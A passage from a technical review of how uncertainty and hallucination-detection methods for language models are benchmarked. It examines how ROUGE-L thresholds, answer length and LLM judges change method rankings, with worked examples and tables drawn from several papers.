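| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 45.6% | 0.835 | 0.810 | 76.6% | 0.738 | 0.729 |
| Exact match | 39.4% | 0.828 | 0.808 | 64.6% | 0.675 | 0.673 |

Semantic entropy keeps its lead under every rule, and Kuhn and colleagues conclude that their results are relatively insensitive to the choice. This is fair for TriviaQA, where the lead only falls from 0.026 to 0.020, but on CoQA it falls from 0.014 to 0.002, nearly a tie. Kuhn and colleagues consider exact match too demanding for CoQA because the right answer to its questions can be worded in many ways.

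Kuhn and colleagues' original paper uses a threshold of 0.3 for the main results and 0.5 only in the robustness check above. Later papers differ on which threshold it used. A 2025 list by Santilli and colleagues gives 0.5, while a 2026 position paper gives 0.3.

The same list gives 0.3 as Farquhar and colleagues' cut-off for *SQuAD*'s token F1. Their methods section gives 0.5, and only for a side experiment with answers of a few words. In the main experiments the models answered in full sentences, which Farquhar and colleagues found never overlap enough with a short reference. So they asked GPT-4 whether each answer meant the same as the reference, and used its yes or no as the label. The list appears to have the two papers' values swapped.

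The values in the table below come from the original papers where possible. The values for Qiu and Miikkulainen, and for the groups led by Fadeeva, Duan, Chen, Vashurin and Aichberger, come from the list by Santilli and colleagues. AlignScore, which Vashurin's group used, is a model trained to score how well one text agrees with another.

| Threshold | Correctness function | Used by | Value taken from |
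|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ROUGE-L (F1) | Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) | original |
| 0.3 | ROUGE-L | Kuhn and colleagues (2023) | original |
| 0.5 | Token F1 | Farquhar and colleagues (2024), short answers | original |
| 0.5 | ROUGE-L (F1) | Fadeeva (2023), Duan (2024), Chen (2024) | list |
| 0.5 | AlignScore | Vashurin (2025) | list |
| 0.9 | SentenceBERT similarity | Chen (2024) | list |
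| 0.1 to 1.0 | ROUGE-L (F1) | Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), Aichberger (2025) | list |
| none | GPT-4 as judge | Farquhar and colleagues (2024), full sentences | original |

Even for ROUGE-L alone, cut-offs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 set very different standards. The F1 version equals twice the number of words the two texts share in the same order, divided by the total number of words in both. If the reference is a single word and the answer contains it, the answer scores above 0.5 only if it is at most two words long, above 0.3 if it is at most five, and above 0.1 if it is at most eighteen. A three-word answer scores exactly 0.5, so it counts as correct if the rule is "at least 0.5" but not if it is "above 0.5".

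The most recent paper in the table also has the most lenient threshold. In *Directional Concentration Uncertainty*, Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues (February 2026) proposed a method that turns ten answers into embeddings and measures how closely they point in the same direction. They compared it with semantic entropy on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks, including TriviaQA, and counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.1. They had asked the models for complete answers, many of which would fail a stricter threshold because of the extra words. But a threshold of 0.1 also lets wrong answers through. If the reference is "the Nile", the answer "the river is the Amazon" scores 0.29 because both contain "the", so it passes at 0.1 and narrowly fails at 0.3.

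### The threshold sweep on TriviaQA

In the trivia test from the first section, Huang and colleagues used the 11,322 questions in TriviaQA's validation set and compared six uncertainty methods on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers:

- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −ln of the probability that the model gave its own answer. If an answer has two words, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, its NLL is −ln(0.45) = 0.80.
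- Semantic entropy works as described above.
- Degree, eigenvalue and eccentricity are three measures that Zhen Lin, Trivedi and Sun proposed in 2023. All three start from a network of sampled answers, in which the links show how strongly the answers imply one another. Degree is one minus the average strength of the links. The eigenvalue measure roughly counts the separate groups of answers, and eccentricity is another measure of how varied the answers are.
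- Verbalised confidence is the percentage the model states when asked how sure it is of its answer.

Huang and colleagues computed each method's AUROC while varying the correctness threshold τ across the range of ROUGE-L scores. NLL looks inferior when τ is below 0.2 and best when it is above 0.8. The usual values, 0.3 and 0.5, lie between these regions. They see no principled way to choose a value.

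The paper doesn't explain why NLL gains from a strict threshold, but a likely reason is that NLL is sensitive to wording. One TriviaQA question asks what provoked the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The reference is "a football match" and GPT-3.5-turbo answered "A soccer match", which shares two of three words and scores 0.67. NLL ranked this answer as more uncertain than about 71% of all answers, while semantic entropy ranked it above about 54%. With τ at 0.5 the answer counts as correct, so semantic entropy's lower uncertainty is better, but with τ at 0.8 it counts as incorrect and NLL does better. One answer hardly affects an AUROC over 11,322 questions, but a strict threshold marks every answer of this kind as incorrect, and unusual wording tends to raise NLL. Answer length may also contribute, since each additional word raises NLL.

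No threshold labels all such answers correctly, as with the names of Obama's children. When asked which two musical notes have no flats, the model answered "B and F" instead of "C and F". This wrong answer scores 0.67, the same as the correct answer about soccer, so both get the same label at every value of τ.

The sweep doesn't contradict the robustness check by Kuhn and colleagues, which started at 0.3 and compared only two methods. Both methods measure how much sampled answers vary, so relabelling is likely to affect them in similar ways. The check didn't include NLL, which scores the one answer the model gave.

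Huang and colleagues found similar inconsistencies when they replaced ROUGE-L with METEOR, another word-matching score, or with embedding similarity, and when they replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with Llama-2-7b-chat. They also found them when they replaced AUROC with the area under the precision–recall curve or with a measure of how accuracy rises as the system withholds more of its most uncertain answers. Both measures need answers labelled correct or incorrect, so both depend on τ.

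The effect of the threshold also depends on the type of task. ROUGE-L scores on TriviaQA cluster near 0 and 1 because a short answer usually matches the reference or misses it entirely. Huang and colleagues also used Meadow, where the model had to write titles for 1,000 abstracts of COVID-19 papers. A generated title usually shares some words with the real one, so more scores fall in the middle of the range. Moving τ therefore relabels more answers and strongly affects the results.

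GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2 are now several generations old, so the method that did best on them may not do best on current models. The problem with thresholds remains, however. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, include a chart, adapted from a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, in which the ranking of uncertainty methods becomes unstable as τ varies. They argue that errors in the correctness function carry through to the AUROC and distort the ranking.

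Their own experiment suggests why rankings change so easily. Using Qwen2.5-32B, they compared the 10% of answers that each method rated most uncertain. Semantic entropy shared only about 24% of these answers with the eigenvalue measure, and about 15% with a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. If two methods flag such different answers, relabelling the borderline ones can easily help one method and hurt the other.

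### Rank-calibration error

Huang and colleagues propose a measure that uses the graded scores directly and needs no τ. It starts from the idea that more uncertain answers should be worse on average. Let reg(u) be the average correctness score of all answers with uncertainty u. For an ideal method, reg(u) falls steadily as u rises, so an answer among the 10% least uncertain also belongs to the 10% with the highest expected score. The rank-calibration error (RCE) measures how far a method departs from this:

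$$\text{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_{U}\Big[\,\big|\,P\big(\text{reg}(U') \geq \text{reg}(U)\big) - P\big(U' \leq U\big)\,\big|\,\Big]$$

U is the uncertainty of a randomly chosen answer, and U′ is the uncertainty of another. The first probability is the share of answers whose expected score is at least as high as that of the answer with uncertainty U, and the second is the share whose uncertainty is no higher than U. For an ideal method, the two probabilities are always equal, so the RCE is 0.

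To estimate reg(u), Huang and colleagues sort the answers by uncertainty and divide them into 20 equal groups, which on TriviaQA gives about 566 answers per group. They average the correctness scores and the uncertainties within each group. For each group, they find the share of other groups that score at least as well and the share that are no more uncertain. The RCE is the average difference between these two shares.

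The five answers from the first section show how this works, if each answer forms its own group. The table lists them from least to most uncertain, as ranked by method 1.

| | C | B | A | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness score | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Share of others scoring at least as high | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Share of others no more uncertain | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
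| Difference | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Method 1's RCE is (0.50 + 0.50)/5 = 0.20. Method 2 ranked the answers A, B, E, D, C, which is the same kind of mistake at the other end of the ranking. It swapped C and E instead of A and C, so its RCE is also 0.20. Method 1 had the higher AUROC at τ = 0.3, and method 2 had the higher AUROC at τ = 0.5. The tie on RCE is reasonable as an overall verdict, but it doesn't help someone who mainly needs to catch the worthless answers, for whom method 1 is better.

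RCE also doesn't measure how strongly uncertainty is related to correctness. If a method's average score falls steadily from 0.61 in the least uncertain group to 0.59 in the most uncertain, its RCE is 0 because the groups are in perfect order. Another method whose average scores fall steadily from 1.0 to 0 also has an RCE of 0, but only that one would be much use for deciding which answers to trust.

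The estimate also depends on the number of questions. With a fifth of the TriviaQA data, the RCE rose from 0.038 to 0.061 for NLL and from 0.059 to 0.098 for semantic entropy. The order of the methods stayed essentially the same, but RCE values from benchmarks of different sizes aren't directly comparable. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't analysed the statistical properties of the estimate thoroughly.

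Most importantly, RCE removes the threshold but still depends on the correctness function. These are the results for GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA with two different word-matching scores (lower is better):

| Method | RCE with ROUGE-L | RCE with METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.038 | 0.146 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.059 | 0.209 |
| Degree | 0.126 | 0.131 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.129 | 0.131 |
| Eccentricity | 0.151 | 0.156 |
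| Verbalised confidence | 0.181 | 0.194 |

NLL is clearly the best method with ROUGE-L, but with METEOR it falls slightly behind degree and the eigenvalue measure. That gap is small enough to be due to chance. Semantic entropy changes much more, dropping from second place to last, well behind those two measures.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe the ranking as robust to the choice of correctness score. As evidence, they quote four RCE values for NLL on TriviaQA, ranging from 0.037 to 0.065. In their full results, those four values are for SQuAD, and the corresponding values for TriviaQA range from 0.038 to 0.146.

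## Answer length as a hidden cause of changed rankings

Huang and colleagues showed that the ranking of uncertainty methods depends on the threshold and the correctness function, but they didn't identify a cause. Santilli and colleagues trace much of this dependence to answer length. Some uncertainty methods assign higher uncertainty to long answers, and some correctness functions give long answers lower scores. Their results will agree even if neither has detected an error.

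### How length enters both scores

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference answer is "Canberra". A model might answer "Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Both answers are right, but their ROUGE-L scores (F1 version) are far apart:

- "Canberra": 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.00
- "The capital of Australia is Canberra": 2 × 1 / (6 + 1) = 0.29

With τ at 0.3 or 0.5, the first answer counts as correct and the second as incorrect.

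Sequence probability, the probability the model assigned to its whole answer, ranks answers the same way as NLL in the previous section. It shrinks with every added token (a word or word fragment that the model produces in one step). If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 in both answers and each of the other five words 0.9, counting each word as one token, the short answer has a probability of 0.80 and the sentence 0.8 × 0.9⁵ = 0.47. The method therefore rates the sentence as more doubtful, even though "Canberra" has the same probability in both.

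Suppose the model answers 100 such questions, all correctly, half in one word and half in a sentence. ROUGE-L marks the 50 sentences as incorrect, and sequence probability gives every sentence a lower score than every one-word answer. Sequence probability therefore gets an AUROC of 1.00 for detecting errors, even though all the answers are correct.

Perplexity, another common method, corrects for length by averaging over the words. It is 1 divided by their geometric mean probability, so a lower value means more confidence. The short answer has a perplexity of 1.25, and the sentence has a lower one, 1.13, because its added words are easy to predict. Perplexity therefore ranks the sentences as more confident than the short answers, and its AUROC on the same 100 answers is 0.

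The threshold controls how much length matters. If an answer of n words contains the whole reference of r words, its score is 2r/(n + r), which exceeds τ only if

$$n < r\left(\frac{2}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

For a one-word reference, this gives the limits from the previous section, and they grow in proportion to the length of the reference.

### Random errors and shared errors

A correctness function that makes mistakes doesn't necessarily change the ranking of methods. Santilli and colleagues distinguish errors that are independent of the uncertainty score from those correlated with it.

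Suppose 10% of the answers labelled correct are really wrong, 10% of those labelled incorrect are really right, and mislabelled right answers are no more or less uncertain than other right answers, and likewise for wrong ones. AUROC compares pairs of answers, one labelled correct and one labelled incorrect. Both labels are right in 81% of these pairs and both are wrong in 1%. The other 18% contain two right answers or two wrong ones, which any method orders as the labels require half the time. A method with a true AUROC of 0.80 therefore gets 0.74, and one with 0.70 gets 0.66. Random errors move every method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so with enough answers the ranking stays the same, provided that the labels are right more often than wrong. The paper's main text calls this estimate "unbiased", but its appendix shows that only the ranking is preserved.

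If labelling errors depend on length, the mislabelled answers are not a random sample. In the Canberra example, the long answers are mislabelled as wrong, and sequence probability also gives them low confidence. Some of the pairs used to compute AUROC therefore contain two right answers, one of them mislabelled. Sequence probability matches the labels in nearly all of these pairs, a method that ignores length matches them in half, and perplexity matches them in fewer than half. Each method's AUROC shifts by a different amount, so the ranking can change.

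The appendix concludes that AUROC comes out too high whenever the function tends to wrongly accept answers that the method is confident about. But the argument shows only that AUROC comes out higher than it would with independent errors. In the example, independent errors lower a method's AUROC from a true value of 0.80 to 0.74, and a weak shared bias might raise it only to 0.77, which is still below the true value.

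Length is one of several possible shared causes. Santilli and colleagues also suggest rare words as a cause, since they can raise uncertainty and reduce overlap with the reference. This would fit the answer "A soccer match" from the previous section, where the reference had "football".

### Eight methods under changing rules

To test this, Santilli and colleagues had four models with about 7 billion parameters each (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) answer questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, SimpleQA and NQ-Open, which contains questions people typed into Google. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", a format that lowers ROUGE-L F1 scores. They compared eight uncertainty methods under seven correctness functions, some with several thresholds. They also included two baselines that count the tokens or characters in an answer and treat shorter answers as more certain.

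The ranking changed with the correctness function. The length baselines were competitive with the real methods under word-overlap and embedding scores, but came last under the LLM judge and AlignScore.

The Spearman correlations in the table show why. Each method's output counts as its confidence, so a positive value in the last four columns means the method tends to be more confident about answers labelled correct. A probe is a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activity, and it must be trained on answers that a correctness function has already labelled.

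| Method | Answer length | ROUGE-L, τ = 0.1 | ROUGE-L, τ = 0.3 | ROUGE-L, τ = 0.5 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness alone | −1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Sequence probability | −0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probe trained on ROUGE-L labels | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probe trained on judge labels | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
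| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At all three ROUGE-L thresholds, shortness alone does at least as well as sequence probability. With the judge's labels, both are close to useless. If half the answers were correct, a correlation of 0.7 would mean an AUROC of about 0.90, and a correlation of 0.1 would mean about 0.56. Perplexity looks worse than guessing at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 but better with the judge's labels.

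The two probes differ only in their training labels, and each does better on the kind of labels it learned from. The probe trained on ROUGE-L labels seems to have learned largely to recognise short answers. The probe trained on judge labels might have learned the judge's quirks, since the same Qwen2.5-72B model supplied both its training labels and its test labels. But its correlation with AlignScore's labels, 0.3, is also the highest of any method in the table, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on being trained and tested with the same judge.

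### Agreement with human markers

Santilli and colleagues had people mark 450 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, to find out which labels to trust. Four people marked each answer. They judged only whether it meant the same as the reference, with instructions to accept extra detail that didn't contradict the reference.

The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

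$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of answers on which two markers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "correct". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The ranges below cover the four human markers.

| Rule | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SimpleQA | All 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, τ = 0.1 | 0.41–0.47 | 0.48–0.55 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.45–0.47 |
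| ROUGE-L F1, τ = 0.3 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.26–0.29 | 0.38–0.48 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1, τ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall, τ = 1.0 | 0.50–0.61 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.65–0.79 | 0.71–0.75 |
| LLM judge | 0.68–0.84 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.70–1.00 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another human | 0.75–0.84 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.60–0.85 | 0.83–0.86 |

A kappa of 0 at τ = 0.5 means that the labels carry no information about the human markers' judgments. Almost no full-sentence answer scores as high as 0.5, so the rule labels nearly every answer incorrect. If most answers are wrong, these labels may still match the markers' judgments often, but no more often than expected by chance.

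The best of these three thresholds is 0.1 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open but 0.3 on SimpleQA. The length of the references could cause this difference. With the reference "Canberra", the correct sentence scores 0.29 and the same sentence with "Sydney" scores 0, so 0.1 separates them but 0.3 rejects both. With the reference "14 March 1987", the answer "The museum first opened to the public on 14 March 1987" scores 0.43. The same answer with the wrong year still scores 0.29 because the day and month match, so 0.3 separates the two but 0.1 accepts both. SimpleQA is also hard (even GPT-4o got most of it wrong), so there are many wrong answers that a lenient threshold could accept.

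The best threshold also depends on how wordy the model is. If Qwen2.5-7B had answered in one or two words, more of its correct answers would have passed at 0.5. A threshold checked against human markers on one dataset with one prompt may therefore fail on a different dataset or prompt.

ROUGE-L recall avoids the length problem because extra words don't lower it, so both Canberra answers score 1.00. But "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" also scores 1.00, and Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could raise its score by listing several guesses.

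### How far to trust a judge

Santilli and colleagues recommend LLM judges. Their judge agreed with the human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other, and its labels were roughly uncorrelated with answer length. However, the human check covered only short factual questions and one answering model, which came from the same Qwen2.5 family as the judge. Santilli and colleagues advise checking any judge against people before using it on a new task. They also warn that using the same model as the judge and as part of an uncertainty method could inflate that method's score.

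Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, tested automated judges used to evaluate uncertainty methods. The judges included rules such as ROUGE-L with a threshold. Four Llama and Qwen models answered 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. People marked the answers, and Ilia and Aziz ranked seven uncertainty methods by AUROC, first with the human labels and then with each judge's labels. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, they classed ROUGE-L as a good judge at a threshold of 0.1 and a medium one at 0.3, which is consistent with the agreement figures above.

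Judging errors lowered the AUROC of the best methods most. On those Llama answers, asking the model to state its confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels, the highest of the seven. Good judges lowered it by 0.11 on average and medium judges by 0.22, while the worst method lost only 0.07 and 0.05. Random errors would also lower the best method's AUROC most, since it starts furthest above 0.5. But random errors can't explain the results on Qwen2.5-7B's TriviaQA answers, where entropy over the wording of sampled answers came last with human labels, at 0.67. Under the poorest judges, its AUROC rose by 0.29 on average, to 0.96, and it usually came first. Chance may account for part of this, because each combination has only 100 answers and strict rules accept few of them.

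Llama-3.1-8B, judging its own answers, was among the three best automated judges, but the wrong answers it accepted tended to be ones to which it had also given a high length-normalised probability. Length-normalised probability therefore got credit for ranking wrong answers as safe. This would be expected if the same error leads a model both to give a wrong answer high probability and to mark it as correct. An outside judge has its own pattern of errors. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, seemed to penalise sequence probability more than ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.1 did.

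Ilia and Aziz found that judges with similarly high agreement with people could still rank uncertainty methods differently. They therefore recommend comparing both a judge's individual marks and its ranking of the methods with those from human labels. Among 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, 61 used an automated judge, and only 14 of those validated it against people.

Judges can also have a length bias. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) lists verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, among judges' known faults, and argues that averaging several judges can't remove the basic limits on what they can establish. A judge with this bias would favour perplexity over sequence probability, the reverse of ROUGE-L's effect. The near-zero correlation with length that Santilli and colleagues found suggests that the bias matters little when a judge compares one sentence with a reference, but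 it isn't evidence about essays or reports.

Correcting for a judge's known error rates can also produce the wrong ranking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined corrections that apply a single estimate of the judge's error rates to every model in a comparison. If those rates differ between models, the corrected comparison can favour the wrong model with high apparent confidence.

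### Length as a real sign of error

Length can be linked to correctness even when the scoring is sound, because hard problems need longer solutions and models get more of them wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested length on five benchmarks with a grader that compares only the final number or option letter, so wordiness can't lower an answer's grade. Output length alone still had an AUROC between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice grades aren't fully independent of length, because the grader marks responses wrong if it can't match them to an option, and these tend to be long. This doesn't affect the mathematics results.

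Even if an answer's length does help predict errors, a method that only tracks length provides no information beyond a word count. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, after Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, ran a similar check on a wide range of methods. They used three recent reasoning models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, and 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Generation length alone had an average AUROC of 0.686, with individual models ranging from 0.677 to 0.701. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by length and computed AUROC within each group to measure how well each method separated right from wrong answers of similar length.

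| Method | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Generation length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average token entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.693 |

TokUR makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how much its predictions vary. It outperforms semantic entropy across all answers but does clearly worse among answers of similar length. U-Lens, the paper's own method, combines average token entropy with signs of uncertainty in the model's internal activity and ranks first in both comparisons.

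A second experiment shows how length alone can change a score. Braun and colleagues gave Gemma 4 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and inserted counting sequences ("1, 2, 3, ...") of up to 20,000 tokens into its reasoning without changing the question or the answer. TokUR and the summed improbability of the words rose with every added number. The averaged measures fell because counting is easy to predict.

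Controlling for length doesn't always change how methods rank. *UMAS* (2026) tested uncertainty methods on systems of several cooperating models, where length alone had an AUROC of 0.663. Within groups of similar length, this fell to 0.560. The paper's own method led the next best by 12.0 points before controlling for length and by 8.2 after, but the ranking of all the methods stayed the same.

Evaluators can also match the answers by length before the test. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, selected hallucinated and sound answers of similar length. Length alone then distinguished the two groups with an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530.

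Another option is to correct the uncertainty scores themselves. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty from answer length, then subtract the prediction from each score. This suits translation, where they found little connection between length and quality. In school mathematics, longer answers were less often correct, and in summarisation, longer summaries scored slightly higher on AlignScore. For these tasks, they fit a second line that predicts quality from length and use it to restore the part of the length effect that reflects quality.

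That second line is reliable only if the quality scores used to fit it are. If they come from ROUGE-L F1, the penalty on long answers shows up in the line as a real drop in quality, which reintroduces the bias. Grouping answers by length doesn't correct the labels either. With one-word references and τ at 0.3, every answer of six or more words counts as incorrect, so the groups of longer answers contain no correct ones and can't contribute to the AUROC.

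## Hallucination detectors rescored by a judge model

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported, and evaluators use uncertainty methods called hallucination detectors to flag such answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) compared six detectors on answers from two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They labelled each answer twice, once by ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. For both models, the best detector changed with the labelling method. The figures below come from the November 2025 revision of the paper, which first appeared in August 2025.

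### The six detectors

The models answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. For each question, they gave one answer with little randomness, which the two graders labelled, and ten with more randomness for the detectors that need several. Three of the detectors, which appeared in earlier sections, use the model's words and their probabilities. Perplexity uses only the labelled answer, while length-normalised entropy and semantic entropy use the other ten.

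The other three use hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each token. EigenScore comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*. It takes one hidden state from each of K answers and measures how widely they are spread:

$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln \lambda_i$$

The λ's are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, plus a small constant that keeps the logarithm defined. The eigenvalues measure the spread in each independent direction. If all ten answers mean the same thing, their hidden states nearly coincide, so most eigenvalues are close to zero and the score is low.

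LogDet needs only one answer and applies the same kind of formula to the hidden states of that answer's tokens. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the logarithm of the volume that the states span, adjusted for the number of tokens. A larger volume counts as a sign of hallucination.

Effective rank, or eRank, also uses one answer. Janiak and colleagues adapted it as a new detector. It estimates how many directions the hidden states really use:

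$$\text{eRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

eRank is 4 when four directions share the spread equally, and 2.56 when one direction has 70% of the spread and the other three have 10% each.

### How the order changed

The table gives each detector's average AUROC over the three question sets, with its rank in brackets. The models were given no example answers in this test.

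| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.765 (1) | 0.638 (4) | 0.765 (3) | 0.611 (4) |
| EigenScore | 0.763 (2) | 0.686 (3) | 0.817 (1) | 0.656 (2) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 (3) | 0.760 (1) | 0.782 (2) | 0.712 (1) |
| Perplexity | 0.715 (4) | 0.725 (2) | 0.737 (4) | 0.570 (5) |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 (5) | 0.617 (5) | 0.679 (5) | 0.633 (3) |
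| LogDet | 0.545 (6) | 0.520 (6) | 0.678 (6) | 0.544 (6) |

Under the judge, eRank falls from first to fourth on Llama's answers, although it had led EigenScore by only 0.002. Semantic entropy ranks first for both models, mainly because its rivals lose more. Its AUROC hardly changes for Llama and falls by 0.070 for Mistral, while EigenScore's falls by 0.161. Three of the six detectors do slightly or clearly better on Llama's answers, although the paper's conclusion mentions steep drops "across all methods".

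Answer length probably accounts for much of the fall in EigenScore and eRank. Both correlate strongly with length (correlations between 0.76 and 0.89), and ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores. Under ROUGE-L, answer length alone beats all six detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.790 for Llama and 0.908 for Mistral. Under the judge, it gets about 0.64 for both models, well below semantic entropy.

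eRank's link to length is partly built in, because a text can't use more directions than it has tokens. The experiments by Yeats and colleagues fit this explanation. They tested matrix entropy, the logarithm of eRank, which therefore ranks answers the same way. It detected answers that repeated themselves with conflicting numbers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00 over three subjects, but got 0.39 on answers cut off early. For plain factual errors, it got 0.56. Yeats and colleagues interpret the first result as sensitivity to incoherence, but the repeated answers were also longer and the cut-off ones shorter.

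### Few-shot prompts

Janiak and colleagues repeated the test with few-shot prompts, which first showed the model five example questions with one- or two-word answers. This brought the two sets of labels closer together. The average difference between a detector's two AUROCs fell from 0.053 to 0.018 for Llama and from 0.122 to 0.082 for Mistral.

The two rankings didn't always become more similar. For Llama, perplexity now came first under both rules, and the Spearman correlation between the rankings rose from 0.49 to 0.83. For Mistral, the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.03. Semantic entropy was fifth of six under ROUGE-L and first under the judge, while perplexity went from second to last. With only six detectors, reordering a few with close scores can change the correlation a lot, but perplexity's score fell substantially, from 0.777 to 0.635.

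Janiak and colleagues suggest that the examples help partly by making the answers' format match the references. For Llama, the examples also bring the two rules closer because they made it refuse far more questions (692 instead of 139 on NQ-Open), and both rules count a refusal as wrong. Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open fell from 43.2% to 29.2% under the judge and rose from 24.2% to 28.1% under the other rule, so most of the convergence comes from the judge accepting fewer answers.

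### The 45.9% drop

The abstract reports performance drops of up to 45.9%. This figure is for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The fall of 0.268 is 45.9% of the lower value, but a drop is normally measured from the starting value, which gives 31%. The paper uses both methods, reporting Llama's average fall on eRank as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another.

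An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the loss is better measured from there than by either percentage. Perplexity's advantage over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, or by 76%. But this is the largest fall among 36 comparisons (six detectors, two models and three question sets), and the AUROC rose in eight of them.

The paper reports even larger differences for the area under the precision–recall curve, but this metric depends on the class balance. A detector that guesses at random scores about the share of answers labeled as hallucinations. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, this share is 92% under ROUGE-L and 61% under the judge, so a random detector's score would fall by about a third when the judge replaces ROUGE-L.

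It is also unclear how perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.852. On Mistral's answers, perplexity tends to fall as length rises (a correlation of −0.42), and ROUGE-L marks most long answers wrong. High perplexity should therefore be a poor sign of error under ROUGE-L, as Santilli and colleagues found. None of the 216 AUROCs for individual question sets in the appendix is below 0.5, although twelve are within 0.02 of it and chance should have put some of those below. Janiak and colleagues may have read each score in whichever direction worked better, which would turn an AUROC of 0.148 into 0.852. In that case, the headline figure comes from treating low perplexity, which normally indicates confidence, as the sign of error.

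The same doubt applies to whether a high or a low eRank signals hallucination. Janiak and colleagues explain that a low eRank may indicate hallucination because the model is ignoring parts of its input. But eRank rises with length, so it could hardly have scored 0.925 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers under ROUGE-L unless high values were treated as the warning sign. *D-Score* (2026) proposes a related detector that treats a wider spread of hidden states as a sign of hallucination.

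Perplexity's AUROC for Mistral on SQuAD is also uncertain. The main results give 0.516, but the starting value is 0.842 in an experiment that repeated the sentences of Mistral's answers. That experiment's starting values on NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's in the main results. If 0.842 is correct, perplexity averages 0.846 under ROUGE-L and replaces EigenScore as the best detector for Mistral, though the best detector under the judge would still be a different one.

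### The 200 answers marked by people

To justify using the judge, Janiak and colleagues had three people mark 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. They report these results:

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L at 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

Precision and recall depend on which class counts as positive. The figures fit if the positive class is hallucination, people found 70 hallucinations, and each grader caught 67 of them. On this reading, the judge flagged 91 answers in all and ROUGE-L flagged 167, so ROUGE-L wrongly rejected 100 of the 130 good answers. These counts also reproduce the last column if "agreement" means Cohen's kappa.

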